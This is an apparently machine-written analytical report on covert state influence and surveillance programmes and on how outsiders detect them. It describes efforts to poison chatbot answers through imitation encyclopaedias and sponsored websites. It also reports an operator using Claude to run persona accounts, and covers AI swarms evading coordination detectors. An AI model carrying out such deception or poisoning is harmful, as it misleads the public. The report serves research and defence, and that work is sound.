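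The American material in the archive's text consists mostly of design plans. A requirements document dated 6 March 2024 includes a template for following that year's presidential election, with panels for candidates, popular topics and campaign donations. The template would copy election forecasts from polling sites, a financial data provider and betting sites, and GoLaxy did not plan to make its own. The section on analysing connections between people contained only a note that the requirements were undecided.

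### 117 members or the 117th Congress

Reports disagree about how many members of the US Congress GoLaxy had profiled. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) gives the number as at least 117 sitting lawmakers. The New York Times reported 117 current and former members, and noted that all the representatives named in the documents were Republicans. The Record reported at least 117 Republican members. The Online Citizen, following Doublethink Lab, described a dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress.

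Doublethink Lab is probably right that "117" refers to the 117th Congress. That Congress sat from January 2021 to January 2023, and most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The three representatives The New York Times named, Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs, all served in it. Some of its members had left office by 2025, which would explain "current and former". The number does not appear in the archive's searchable text, so it probably comes from a slide stored as an image, where someone could easily mistake the name of a Congress for a count of its members. "Republicans" seems to describe only the examples shown.

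If this is right, GoLaxy claimed to have data on more than 500 members of Congress, over four times as many as the first reports suggested. But the documents don't show how detailed the data was, and an entry could contain little more than a public biography.

### What GoLaxy did with the system

Doublethink Lab confidently attributes four social media accounts to GoLaxy. Company engineers, whose names and photographs appear elsewhere in the documents, had followed or befriended two of them. One account was still active when Doublethink Lab published its findings. This is good evidence that GoLaxy ran persona accounts, although four is far fewer than the hundreds it claimed.

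*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of China's opinion-monitoring industry, found that the accounts were at an early stage and did not appear to be part of sophisticated campaigns. It also found that fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing, and that GoLaxy had struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. GoLaxy gave each persona one device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, which made the personas harder to detect but made each additional one more expensive.

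GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool, had done no work on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere, and was not affiliated with any government body. But the weekly report on Taiwan's election has the company's name on it. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) traced part of GoLaxy's ownership to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and listed Communist Party offices in Tibet and Qinghai among its customers. Former American officials also told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence.

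The denial isn't credible, but that doesn't prove the strongest accusations. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* stated that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" sophisticated AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The New York Times reported that the company had used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policy, and had pushed messages that played down opposition to the Hong Kong security law. But the newspaper could not tell from the documents whether GoPro had generated or distributed any propaganda automatically.

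There is even less evidence that the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Public opposition eventually forced China to abandon its Covid policy. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party stayed in power, though weakened, and experts disagree about whether GoLaxy had anything to do with that. Former American officials said they had seen no evidence that the company ran influence operations in the United States.

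### The Social Design Agency's imitation encyclopaedias

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow firm that the US, the UK and the European Union have sanctioned for spreading disinformation for the Kremlin. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covers 73 leaked files dated from May 2023 to April 2026. The firm planned to build imitation encyclopaedias, news sites and false think tanks, partly to influence AI chatbots' answers.

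Chatbots learn from text on the web, and many also search the web before they answer. An operator can therefore publish false pages, link them to one another so that search engines rank them higher, and hope that AI companies' software collects them. One supposed think tank, the World Center for Strategic Studies, rewrote a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations. It added the conclusion, absent from the original, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis.

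According to a planning document for Germany dated 15 January 2026, the project had created 200,000 web pages. Its goals included editing 100 articles a month for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. The SDA did not name the sites, so outsiders cannot check the total. It also cannot train another company's model just by publishing pages, because that company decides what text to use. Baker and Bengani report no test of whether any chatbot's answers changed.

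Experts disagree about how well this could work. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia seldom last because they have too few editors to stay up to date. But a site meant for AI systems doesn't need loyal readers. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, thought English-language chatbots might be able to resist such material. She was more worried about smaller languages, for which AI companies may have too few specialists to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

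The SDA had a similar plan for Armenia, which held an election on 7 June 2026. Its proposal, dated 14 April, was to copy Wikipedia, track which pages attracted the most readers and insert its own stories into them. Some of the stories would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The SDA hoped the copy would attract 5,000 visitors a day within three months, a deadline that fell after the election.

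Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that shared one internet address. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian role, and one site's hosting company had an office there. This suggests a link between the sites and the proposal but does not prove one, because the sites' registrations date from January, three months before the date on the proposal. Their provider suspended the sites on 9 June, two days after the vote.

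Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom Russian campaigns had attacked with false stories, won decisively. The result went against the SDA's aim, but the campaign may still have reduced his margin. The imitation sites were a small part of the Russian effort. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) collected more than 1,650 original posts from 45 campaigns against Armenia on X in the year to June.

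The SDA judged its own success mostly by counting views. In one case study, it reported 86 million views for a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought his mother two flats in Dubai, 10 million of them from posts by 19 "project contractors". It reported 10.6 million for another false story, that Pashinyan had bought a French villa. A view shows only that a post appeared on someone's screen. SDA staff also noted that Pashinyan had been forced to deny the villa story, which is slightly better evidence because it shows that the story affected at least what he talked about.

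### PAUK, the tool the FSB never received

PAUK ("spider" in Russian) was a monitoring tool meant to help FSB officers follow the news and look people up. It had no persona accounts or propaganda functions. Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026) describe the project in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*, using files from its contractor, Micord, a little-known company in Kazan. Hackers broke into Micord's systems in December 2025 and gave the files to a Russian rights group, which shared them with the news outlet IStories.

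Software would collect reports from selected websites and Telegram channels, and officers would edit and rate them for daily briefings to the FSB's leaders. A second, closed part would store the approved reports alongside material from restricted sources. Officers could search it through a chatbot, whose answers might include a person's full name, date of birth, phone number and car registration. The FSB planned to start with 30 users and perhaps expand to 400.

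The customer was the FSB's Second Service, which earlier investigations had linked to surveillance of opposition figures and protest movements. To train and test the system, the FSB gave Micord briefings from January 2024 to June 2025. IStories analysed nearly 5,000 items in them and found more than 550 reports from independent Russian media. In the first half of 2025, one item in six came from Activatica, a site that covers civic activism and state repression. The subjects included a protest over utility prices in Ufa and another over moving an ambulance station. The FSB was therefore already following small local protests without PAUK, which would have made that easier.

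Micord planned to use Llama 2, a language model that its American developer, Meta, lets others download. If Micord had run it on its own computers, Meta would not have seen what officers asked it. The company stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system. The hack came later, so exposure cannot have caused the failure.

### How investigators authenticate leaked files

The best checks compare a leak with records that a forger could not have changed. The SDA files include screenshots of software that managed 42 websites. Bloomberg looked the sites up in archives of the domain name system, the internet's directory, which show where a site had been hosted. All 42 had existed, and almost all had been hosted at one Russian internet address that also appears in the files.

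A court can provide a similar check. According to VSquare, SDA files obtained by the news outlet Delfi Estonia describe the planning of a provocation for which a Serbian court later convicted three men, finding that Russian intelligence had directed them. Delfi's files came from a communications platform that Kremlin employees also used, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*.

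Style and dates are weaker evidence. Most of Bloomberg's files have no SDA logo. European officials and researchers judged them genuine partly because they resembled SDA documents that the US Justice Department and European media had published in 2024, but a forger could have imitated those documents. RFE/RL dated one internal report from its metadata, the hidden information stored with a file, but anyone with the file can alter it.

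Doublethink Lab was able to match engineers in the GoLaxy documents to real social media profiles. The archive's dull pages also suggest that it is authentic, since a forger would have little reason to write rules for page numbering or leave half a planning form blank. But confirming some pages does not rule out that someone added or altered others, and GoLaxy's claims could be false even if it wrote every page.

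### Why sales pitches overstate

Much of what GoLaxy wrote was meant to win support. At the end of both GoPro scripts, the speakers ask the academy's leaders to help them work more closely with party, military and security bodies. In one, they claim the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence and other agencies already use parts of the system. In the other, they say they have taken only the first step of a "Long March" and cannot yet fully meet the state's needs. They add that the project has no state funding.

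The project looks smaller in internal plans. In its plan for 2021, the team put off identifying GoPro's main users until 2022 and 2023, and named only one person to develop accounts. In a sales plan for 2020, GoLaxy set a target of 42 million yuan for its security business and assigned more than half of it to three salespeople it had not yet hired.

It therefore helps to know who each document was written for. Engineers writing to colleagues have less reason to exaggerate than salespeople do, because they will soon have to make the system work. Admissions of weakness are generally more reliable than boasts, but they can also be self-serving. A team that wants money, for example, has a reason to stress how hard it is to raise accounts abroad.

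GoLaxy also relied on other people's exaggerations when it used exposed American and British programmes to sell its own work. In a research proposal, it credited Cambridge Analytica with helping to elect Donald Trump and with an important role in Brexit, though the British regulator found that Cambridge Analytica had probably oversold its methods. GoLaxy even gave it a part in Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, years before Cambridge Analytica existed. The proposal also cited USAID's disguised social network in Cuba as a reason for China to build such systems.

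Sorting the main claims by stage gives a more modest picture than the pitches do:

| Claim | Furthest stage supported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy profiled Hong Kong Twitter users | Built | Internal progress note with counts and network addresses |
| GoLaxy monitored Taiwan's election debate | Used | Finished weekly report from December 2023 |
| GoLaxy ran hundreds of persona accounts | Used, on a small scale | Working rules; four accounts found by Doublethink Lab |
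| GoLaxy created 100 virtual characters for Taiwan | Planned | Project description |
| The SDA made 200,000 German pages to influence chatbots | Planned | The SDA's own count, with no sites named |
| The SDA copied Wikipedia for Armenia | Built, if the link is right | Three sites that partly match the proposal |
| The SDA spread the story about Zelensky's family | Used | SDA case study; the story's spread on social media |
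| Micord built PAUK for the FSB | Planned and partly developed | Project files; no working system delivered |

None of these claims reaches the last stage.

### How governments reacted

The published reports contain few official reactions. Germany's domestic intelligence agency told Bloomberg that it knew of the SDA leak but would not comment. Baker and Bengani quote no Armenian official on the files. An Armenian media outlet, the Fact Investigation Platform, was the first to report on some of them. It found descriptions of both completed and planned campaigns, according to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia*. Neither Taipei Times nor The Online Citizen reports a response from Taiwan's government to the GoLaxy papers.

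Former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had already been watching GoLaxy for signs of interference in American politics. The paper also reported that the Trump administration had dismantled teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that used to warn the public about foreign campaigns. Two of GoLaxy's partners had been on an American trade blacklist since 2019. Doublethink Lab argued that the leak gave governments grounds for further sanctions.

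The sponsoring states said even less. Neither the Kremlin's spokesman nor the SDA responded to Bloomberg. The New York Times article includes GoLaxy's denial but no comment from the Chinese government, and Feoktistov and Koroleva report no response from the FSB.

The SDA's files give the clearest evidence of whether exposure changed anything, because they cover the period after an earlier disclosure. In September 2024 the US Justice Department published evidence of the firm's work for the Kremlin, some of it from minutes taken by its founder, Ilya Gambashidze. That December, someone in an SDA chat drew up questions for "Ilya", including why he had kept notes of closed meetings. Disclosure and sanctions had made the staff more careful about secrecy, but more than a year later the firm was still planning campaigns in several countries.

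GoLaxy's first visible response after The New York Times contacted it was to begin removing references to its national security work from its website. Even if GoLaxy closed, its customers would have other suppliers. According to Ohlberg, Chinese government offices buy opinion monitoring from many competing firms, some of which also work on foreign platforms.

A shortage of computer chips may have restrained Geedge Networks, another Chinese company, more than publicity has restrained these two. Geedge sells internet censorship and surveillance systems, and a large set of its files leaked in September 2025. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found that Geedge's researchers wanted to use language models on people the authorities considered "harmful", to predict what they would do next and with whom. In files from 2024, the researchers complained that they had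 too few graphics processors, the chips that run such models, and turned to simpler methods.

Benson and Goldstein attribute Geedge's chip shortage to American export controls, which they want tightened. The controls were probably only part of the cause, because demand for chips was also rising fast within China. Benson and Goldstein caution that Geedge was finding ways around the shortage, and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hoped.

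## Outside observation: what platforms, filings and software reveal

Some covert programmes come to light without a leak or a theft. Outsiders find them by reading what operators type into a rented AI model, comparing accounts on a social network, taking software apart or searching public records. Nobody could study GoLaxy and the Social Design Agency closely until their files got out, but the programmes in this section left evidence with other people during ordinary work, for example when someone asked a chatbot to tidy up a report.

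### What operators tell a chatbot

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, look for customers who break their rules. The companies close those customers' accounts and publish some of the cases. Several operators revealed more by using a chatbot for office work than by using it to write propaganda.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, possibly in China, who wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content on behalf of a government client. OpenAI also banned a second user, likely connected to a government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would track the travel of people the authorities had put in that category. The Uyghurs are a mostly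 Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China.

These were plans to watch people and anticipate their actions, and a provider sees little of such a project once the planning documents are written. The first user never ran the monitoring on ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify that any government body had used the tool. When OpenAI mentioned the Uyghur proposal again in June 2026, it attributed the proposal to "Chinese government entities", dropping the earlier "likely" without describing any new evidence.

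OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much fuller case. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement regularly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025 the same user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister that month. The six-part plan included sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs to distract from relations with China. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a report that described the campaign as already running and covered five of the six parts.

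The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI's investigators then found on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to images mocking Takaichi. Hardly anyone had seen them by 28 November, when no YouTube video from the campaign had more than four views and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108.

The user's other reports described a far larger programme, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and more than 100 tactics. Operators claimed to have spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had described a wave of such posts in 2023. The operators also claimed to have posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, a claim OpenAI could not check. Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote the ten-phase analysis of online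 operations and now investigates them for OpenAI, told reporters the effort was "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

Some of the user's figures were unflattering, which makes the rest of the reports somewhat easier to believe. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user also recorded that, within days, platforms had taken down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi.

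The account gave OpenAI useful evidence about the programme, but banning it probably had little effect on the programme itself. The campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead after the model refused to plan it. The user also wrote that teams had experimented with models they ran themselves, including the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

Refusals can also be partial. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that likely originated in China. A user in one group asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. The other group, probably the social media team of a private company with provincial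 government clients, asked ChatGPT to edit a work report on how to build trustworthy personas on Facebook and keep the platform from noticing that they were coordinated.

OpenAI had a stake in this investigation. One campaign blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts connected to the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. A company that needs data centres benefits if the public associates opposition to them with foreign propaganda. But OpenAI acknowledged that the operators had taken up existing public concerns, and it found no sign that either campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

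In other cases a provider's evidence has led to organisations outside the chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts and led to a supposed expert community in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Russian campaign, which used a front called the Social Research Center. Its operators had hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They therefore could not have leaked the Russian connection, but the operators named the centre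 in internal reports they wrote with ChatGPT. Drafting such reports was their main use of OpenAI's models, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

OpenAI put this campaign in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI had never rated a campaign so highly, and did so partly because this one had likely led politicians in several countries to comment in public. But the operators had also asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for, even where they had played no part. A provider therefore has to check such reports against activity elsewhere.

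*Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial operator that used Claude to run more than 100 persona accounts for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a post. Anthropic banned the operator but could not identify the clients.

The method works poorly when operators spread the work among several models, because each provider then sees only one part, which may look innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the operators the company caught appeared to be using several models. None of the cases above involves an American government agency. Outsiders cannot tell whether such agencies avoid commercial chatbots for this work, or whether the providers don't look for them or don't publish what they find.

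### Accounts that behave alike

Social media platforms find influence operations mostly by noticing that supposedly unrelated accounts have too much in common. A platform can see whether accounts log in from the same internet address, use the same device or registered with related phone numbers. Outside researchers usually see only public behaviour, so they compare posting times, wording, pictures and links.

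Investigators have to work out how much similarity between accounts chance would produce. Suppose 10,000 accounts each share 10 links in a week, picked at random from 1,000 in circulation. About one pair of accounts in a million would have at least four links in common. Since 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, around 50 pairs would match by accident. Requiring at least five common links brings the expected number of accidental matches below one. But real people follow the same news and copy their friends, which produces many more innocent matches, so investigators look for several kinds of similarity together.

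The best-known use of this method against Western governments came in August 2022. Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed two overlapping sets of accounts for breaking their rules on false identities and coordination. They gave the data to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which together published *Unheard Voice*. Over almost five years the accounts had promoted the United States and its allies in Central Asia and the Middle East and attacked Russia, China and Iran. Some used computer-generated faces, and others posed as independent news outlets. The accounts had little success. The average tweet received 0.49 likes, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

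The researchers did not name a sponsor. Twitter gave the presumptive countries of origin as the United States and Britain, and Meta later linked its set of accounts to people associated with the US military. In September 2022 the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, had told the military commands that run online influence campaigns to account for their work. Outside detection had produced an official reaction without an insider or a vote in Congress. But Reuters reported in 2024 that a Pentagon audit had criticised a contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where its accounts came from. A contractor that acts on such criticism will be harder to detect. The review did not end this work, since the same company later won a contract to continue it.

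Platforms can also choose not to act on what they see. In December 2022, Lee Fang reported in The Intercept that Twitter had in 2017 given special treatment to a list of accounts at the US military's request, and that some of the accounts later hid their military connection. Twitter employees knew about some of these accounts well before the company removed them.

AI could make detection harder even where a platform is willing to act. Schroeder and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, groups of AI agents that would adapt as people respond and work across platforms with little human supervision. Older bots repeated the same text on a fixed schedule, but each account in a swarm could have its own slang, interests and posting hours, and choose its own links. In the example above, the accounts would then share no more links than expected by chance, so the test would not detect them.

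The agents would still have to push opinion in the same direction, so detectors could look for groups of accounts whose arguments shift together. But people in a real protest movement also start saying similar things at the same time, and operators could train their agents to imitate such a movement. Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any detector to be foolproof. They want platforms to monitor traffic continuously, with public audits, so that operators have to spend more and run a higher risk of discovery. They doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because false accounts increase the activity that platforms sell to advertisers.

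The threat from AI swarms is so far mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and expects teams of people and AI systems to come first. Anthropic's case fits that description, since people set the aims and the model managed the accounts. The campaign against Takaichi was much cruder. Its operators posted the same images and unusual hashtag on several sites, which allowed OpenAI to find them.

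Platforms may also miss a programme that only predicts behaviour, because it may post nothing. Such a programme needs to collect data, and a platform may notice software copying large numbers of profiles, but it cannot tell from the copying what the collector will do with them.

### A police app taken apart

Investigators can learn about a prediction system by examining the software its users carry. In Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and police home visits, and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officers use to send information to the platform and receive instructions from it, and examined the code with help from Cure53, a security company in Berlin.

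This technique is called reverse engineering. The investigators could study the police system without logging in to it, because an app contains the forms its users fill in, the menus they choose from and the messages they can receive. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reported that officers had to record details down to a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The app listed 36 types of people who needed attention and 51 network tools that the authorities treated as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Officers could receive orders to investigate someone who had used an unusual amount of electricity or was driving a car registered to somebody else.

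Code can also mislead investigators, because programmers leave unused code in software. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. It later corrected this, because the Face++ code did not work and Megvii did not seem to have collaborated on the app. The calculations that decide who is suspicious run on a server, not on the phone, so the investigators could see what went in and what came out but not the formula.

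The app showed how the platform worked but not how many people it had flagged. The China Cables, classified documents that insiders leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, gave figures in November 2019 and showed that officials had used the platform to decide whom to detain. According to one bulletin, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and arrested 706. Chinese officials called the documents fabrications, but they closely matched an account of the platform that Human Rights Watch had published six months earlier from independent evidence.

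Foreign governments reacted, including the United States, which in October 2019 restricted sales of American technology to the Xinjiang police and several Chinese surveillance companies. In July 2020 it froze any American assets of the region's police bureau and Communist Party secretary. The official reasons covered the whole campaign of repression, so the app's contribution to these decisions is hard to judge. No Chinese legislature held an inquiry or cut the platform's budget, and China's national parliament does not act against the party's security policy. Sanctions can make equipment more expensive for a sponsor that needs foreign parts, but they can't force it to release its files or make its officials testify.

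Officials still seem to want to predict what Uyghurs will do. A user entered the proposal for an inflow warning model into ChatGPT about six years after the Xinjiang platform's app became publicly known. Nothing connects the proposal to that platform, but whoever wrote it expected an official customer to want such a model.

### Requests, filings and public code

Public records can expose a programme that leaves no trace on a social network. In April 2025 Statewatch, a British civil liberties group, published documents about a UK Ministry of Justice project to study how to predict who would commit murder. Statewatch had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a public body. The ministry had called the work the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Researchers used data on between 100,000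 and 500,000 people, some of it from Greater Manchester Police.

Statewatch and the ministry disagreed about whose data the project used. The police agreement listed information about victims and about people's mental health, addiction and self-harm, and Statewatch concluded that the project used records of people with no conviction. The ministry replied that the project was for research and had used only data on people with at least one conviction. A data-sharing agreement sets out what one body may send to another, so it doesn't show what the researchers used. It is still strong evidence of what officials had considered useful, and without it the ministry might never have explained the project publicly.

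Anyone using this method has to suspect that a record exists and ask the right body for it. The ministry's new title would have made that harder, because few people who were worried about murder prediction would think to search for "risk assessment".

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do publicity or political work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) uses these filings to describe an attempt to shape chatbot answers. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered his company Clock Tower X on 18 September 2025. The company had signed a contract ten days earlier with the German branch of the advertising group Havas, with the State of Israel as the supervising entity. The work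 included making websites and content to produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

The idea resembles the Social Design Agency's imitation encyclopaedias, except that this sponsor had to say who it was. The footer of one resulting site, allyvia.org, states that Clock Tower X distributes its material for Israel. But readers may never visit the site. In a test that Drop Site News published in July 2026, the AI search engine Perplexity answered that closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, with allyvia.org as its top source. The answer did not mention who had paid for the site, so a user who read only the answer would not have seen the sponsorship disclosed in the filing and the footer.

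YAC News says it used Claude to research and draft the article, which may therefore contain mistakes, but the article gives a registration number and dates that anyone can check against the Justice Department's records. Its evidence that the plan worked is weaker, because a citation shows that the chatbot found the page but not that the page changed the answer. To test that, someone would have to ask the same question many times both with and without the site available.

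The filings also showed that Israel had paid a second company, Piro Inc., to run a think tank, which published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days. The law requires agents to disclose their work but does not limit how much they publish, so an agent that files correctly can continue.

Purchasing documents reveal programmes at an earlier stage. Biddle (2025), in *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”*, reported on a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. It wanted groups of AI agents with specialised roles to "increase the scale of influence operations" overseas. Its stated reasons were that online events move too fast for military staff to keep up, and that a suitable program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

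A spokesman, Dan Lessard, confirmed that the command was pursuing AI tools. He said that Pentagon rules required human oversight and decision-making, and that the operations did not target the American public. Staff who are too slow to write the messages would probably also be too slow to approve each one. They could approve the aims of a campaign and leave the individual posts to the software, which would satisfy a loose reading of "oversight". The list is evidence only that the command planned to use such tools.

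People sometimes publish their software by accident or without thinking about who might read it. In November 2026 The Washington Sun found the code for a program called Caucus Pulse in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing website. According to Truthout, a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives, had built it with Claude to monitor public statements by House Democrats and the party's factions. The staffer had bought tens of thousands of the lawmakers' posts from X. The purpose was to improve Jeffries's messaging.

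Jeffries's spokeswoman, Christie Stephenson, said he had not known about the program. She called it a "short-lived experiment" that a staffer ran in a personal capacity, without official resources or the involvement of the leader's office. Instructions in the code describe its user as a research analyst in that office. This fits poorly with a purely private project but does not refute her account, since someone trying out a tool at home may still describe their real job to it. The code does not show whether anyone else in the office saw the results.

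Caucus Pulse is a marginal case of a covert programme. It studied at most a few hundred politicians, using public posts that their offices expect rivals and allies to read. But the lawmakers apparently did not know that a colleague's staffer was sorting them by faction. The case also shows that one person can now build a monitoring system with a commercial AI model and a purchased set of posts. A newspaper learned of Caucus Pulse only because its code was public.

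### Sponsors that keep the work to themselves

A sponsor can best defeat these methods by running its own AI model, so that no outside provider can read its requests, and by working through a body that has no duty to publish or hand over records. Intelligence agencies are commonly exempt from such duties by law.

| Method | If the sponsor runs its own model | If the sponsor need not file or answer requests |
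|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Fails, unless staff also use a rented model | Still works |
| Comparison of accounts | Still works, but less well against varied, adaptive agents | Still works |
| Analysis of software | Works if outsiders get a copy | Works if outsiders get a copy |
| Filings and information requests | Still works | Fails |

A sponsor may find the first decision difficult to enforce. The Chinese teams apparently had their own models, but OpenAI still learned about their work because one person preferred ChatGPT for editing reports. A strict rule against outside tools would have prevented this. Such rules are common in secret work, but people often break them.

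An influence operation must put its messages where strangers can see them, and platforms removed many of the accounts attacking Takaichi without any help from OpenAI. But platforms and providers have nothing to examine if a state agency makes predictions using only its own records and model, and shares them only with its own officers. Statewatch could ask about the homicide project because the Ministry of Justice must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover Britain's intelligence agencies.

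## Experiments: how well people can be predicted and steered

A covert programme can go undetected and still make wrong forecasts or persuade nobody. Neither the inquiry into Cambridge Analytica nor GoLaxy's leaked files settled whether those companies could change anyone's mind. Experimenters can measure prediction by comparing a model's predictions with what people say and do, and persuasion by recording people's opinions before and after someone tries to change them.

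### Building a synthetic respondent

To make a synthetic respondent, a researcher describes a person to a language model and asks it to answer a survey question as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions that together match a country's population produces results that look like a poll's.

Argyle and colleagues introduced this "silicon sampling" in 2023, using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They took their descriptions from real participants in the American National Election Study, an academic survey of voters. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the tetrachoric correlation between the model's answers and the participants' answers as 0.90 to 0.94. This statistic measures how closely two yes-or-no answers go together, with 1 as a perfect match. But the descriptions included each person's party, which is already a very good guide to how an American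 votes.

Covert sponsors have a particular reason to want the method to work, because simulating a population would let them study it without approaching anyone. Interviewers have to approach people, who may ask who is paying, as the Chilean academics did about Camelot.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues showing that simulated answers can misrepresent how much people and groups differ. Other researchers found that a model's answers changed with the order and labels of the options.

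### Tests against real surveys

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, set the method a harder test in 2026. It made a "digital twin" of each person in samples of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 from three of its own surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Pew gave the model each person's age, income, county, religious attendance, past votes and similar facts.
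2. It added 71 items from a survey about politics that the same person had taken in 2025.
3. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote notes on each person in the voice of a social scientist, to bring out what the raw answers implied.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 took the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers left in the prompt to keep it consistent.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the twins' answers differed from the public's by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. On about 28% of the questions, the average difference was over 15 points.

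| Answer | Real public | Synthetic public |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Donald Trump's performance, April 2026 | 34% | 46% |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 36% | 48% |
| Approve of the strikes (Republicans only) | 67% | 93% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

Some of the worst errors concerned recent events. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), Trump's real approval rating fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the synthetic rating was 46% in both months. The real rating had last been that high in February 2025. The twins also overstated support for the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. This would be a serious weakness in a system meant to forecast unrest, since revolts often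 follow sudden changes.

But Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions in earlier surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points, so out-of-date information can't be the whole explanation.

The synthetic public's answers were also too uniform. On nearly half the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins said China gains more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of real adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) points out that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. For example, 97% of the Hispanic twins were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% of real Hispanic adults.

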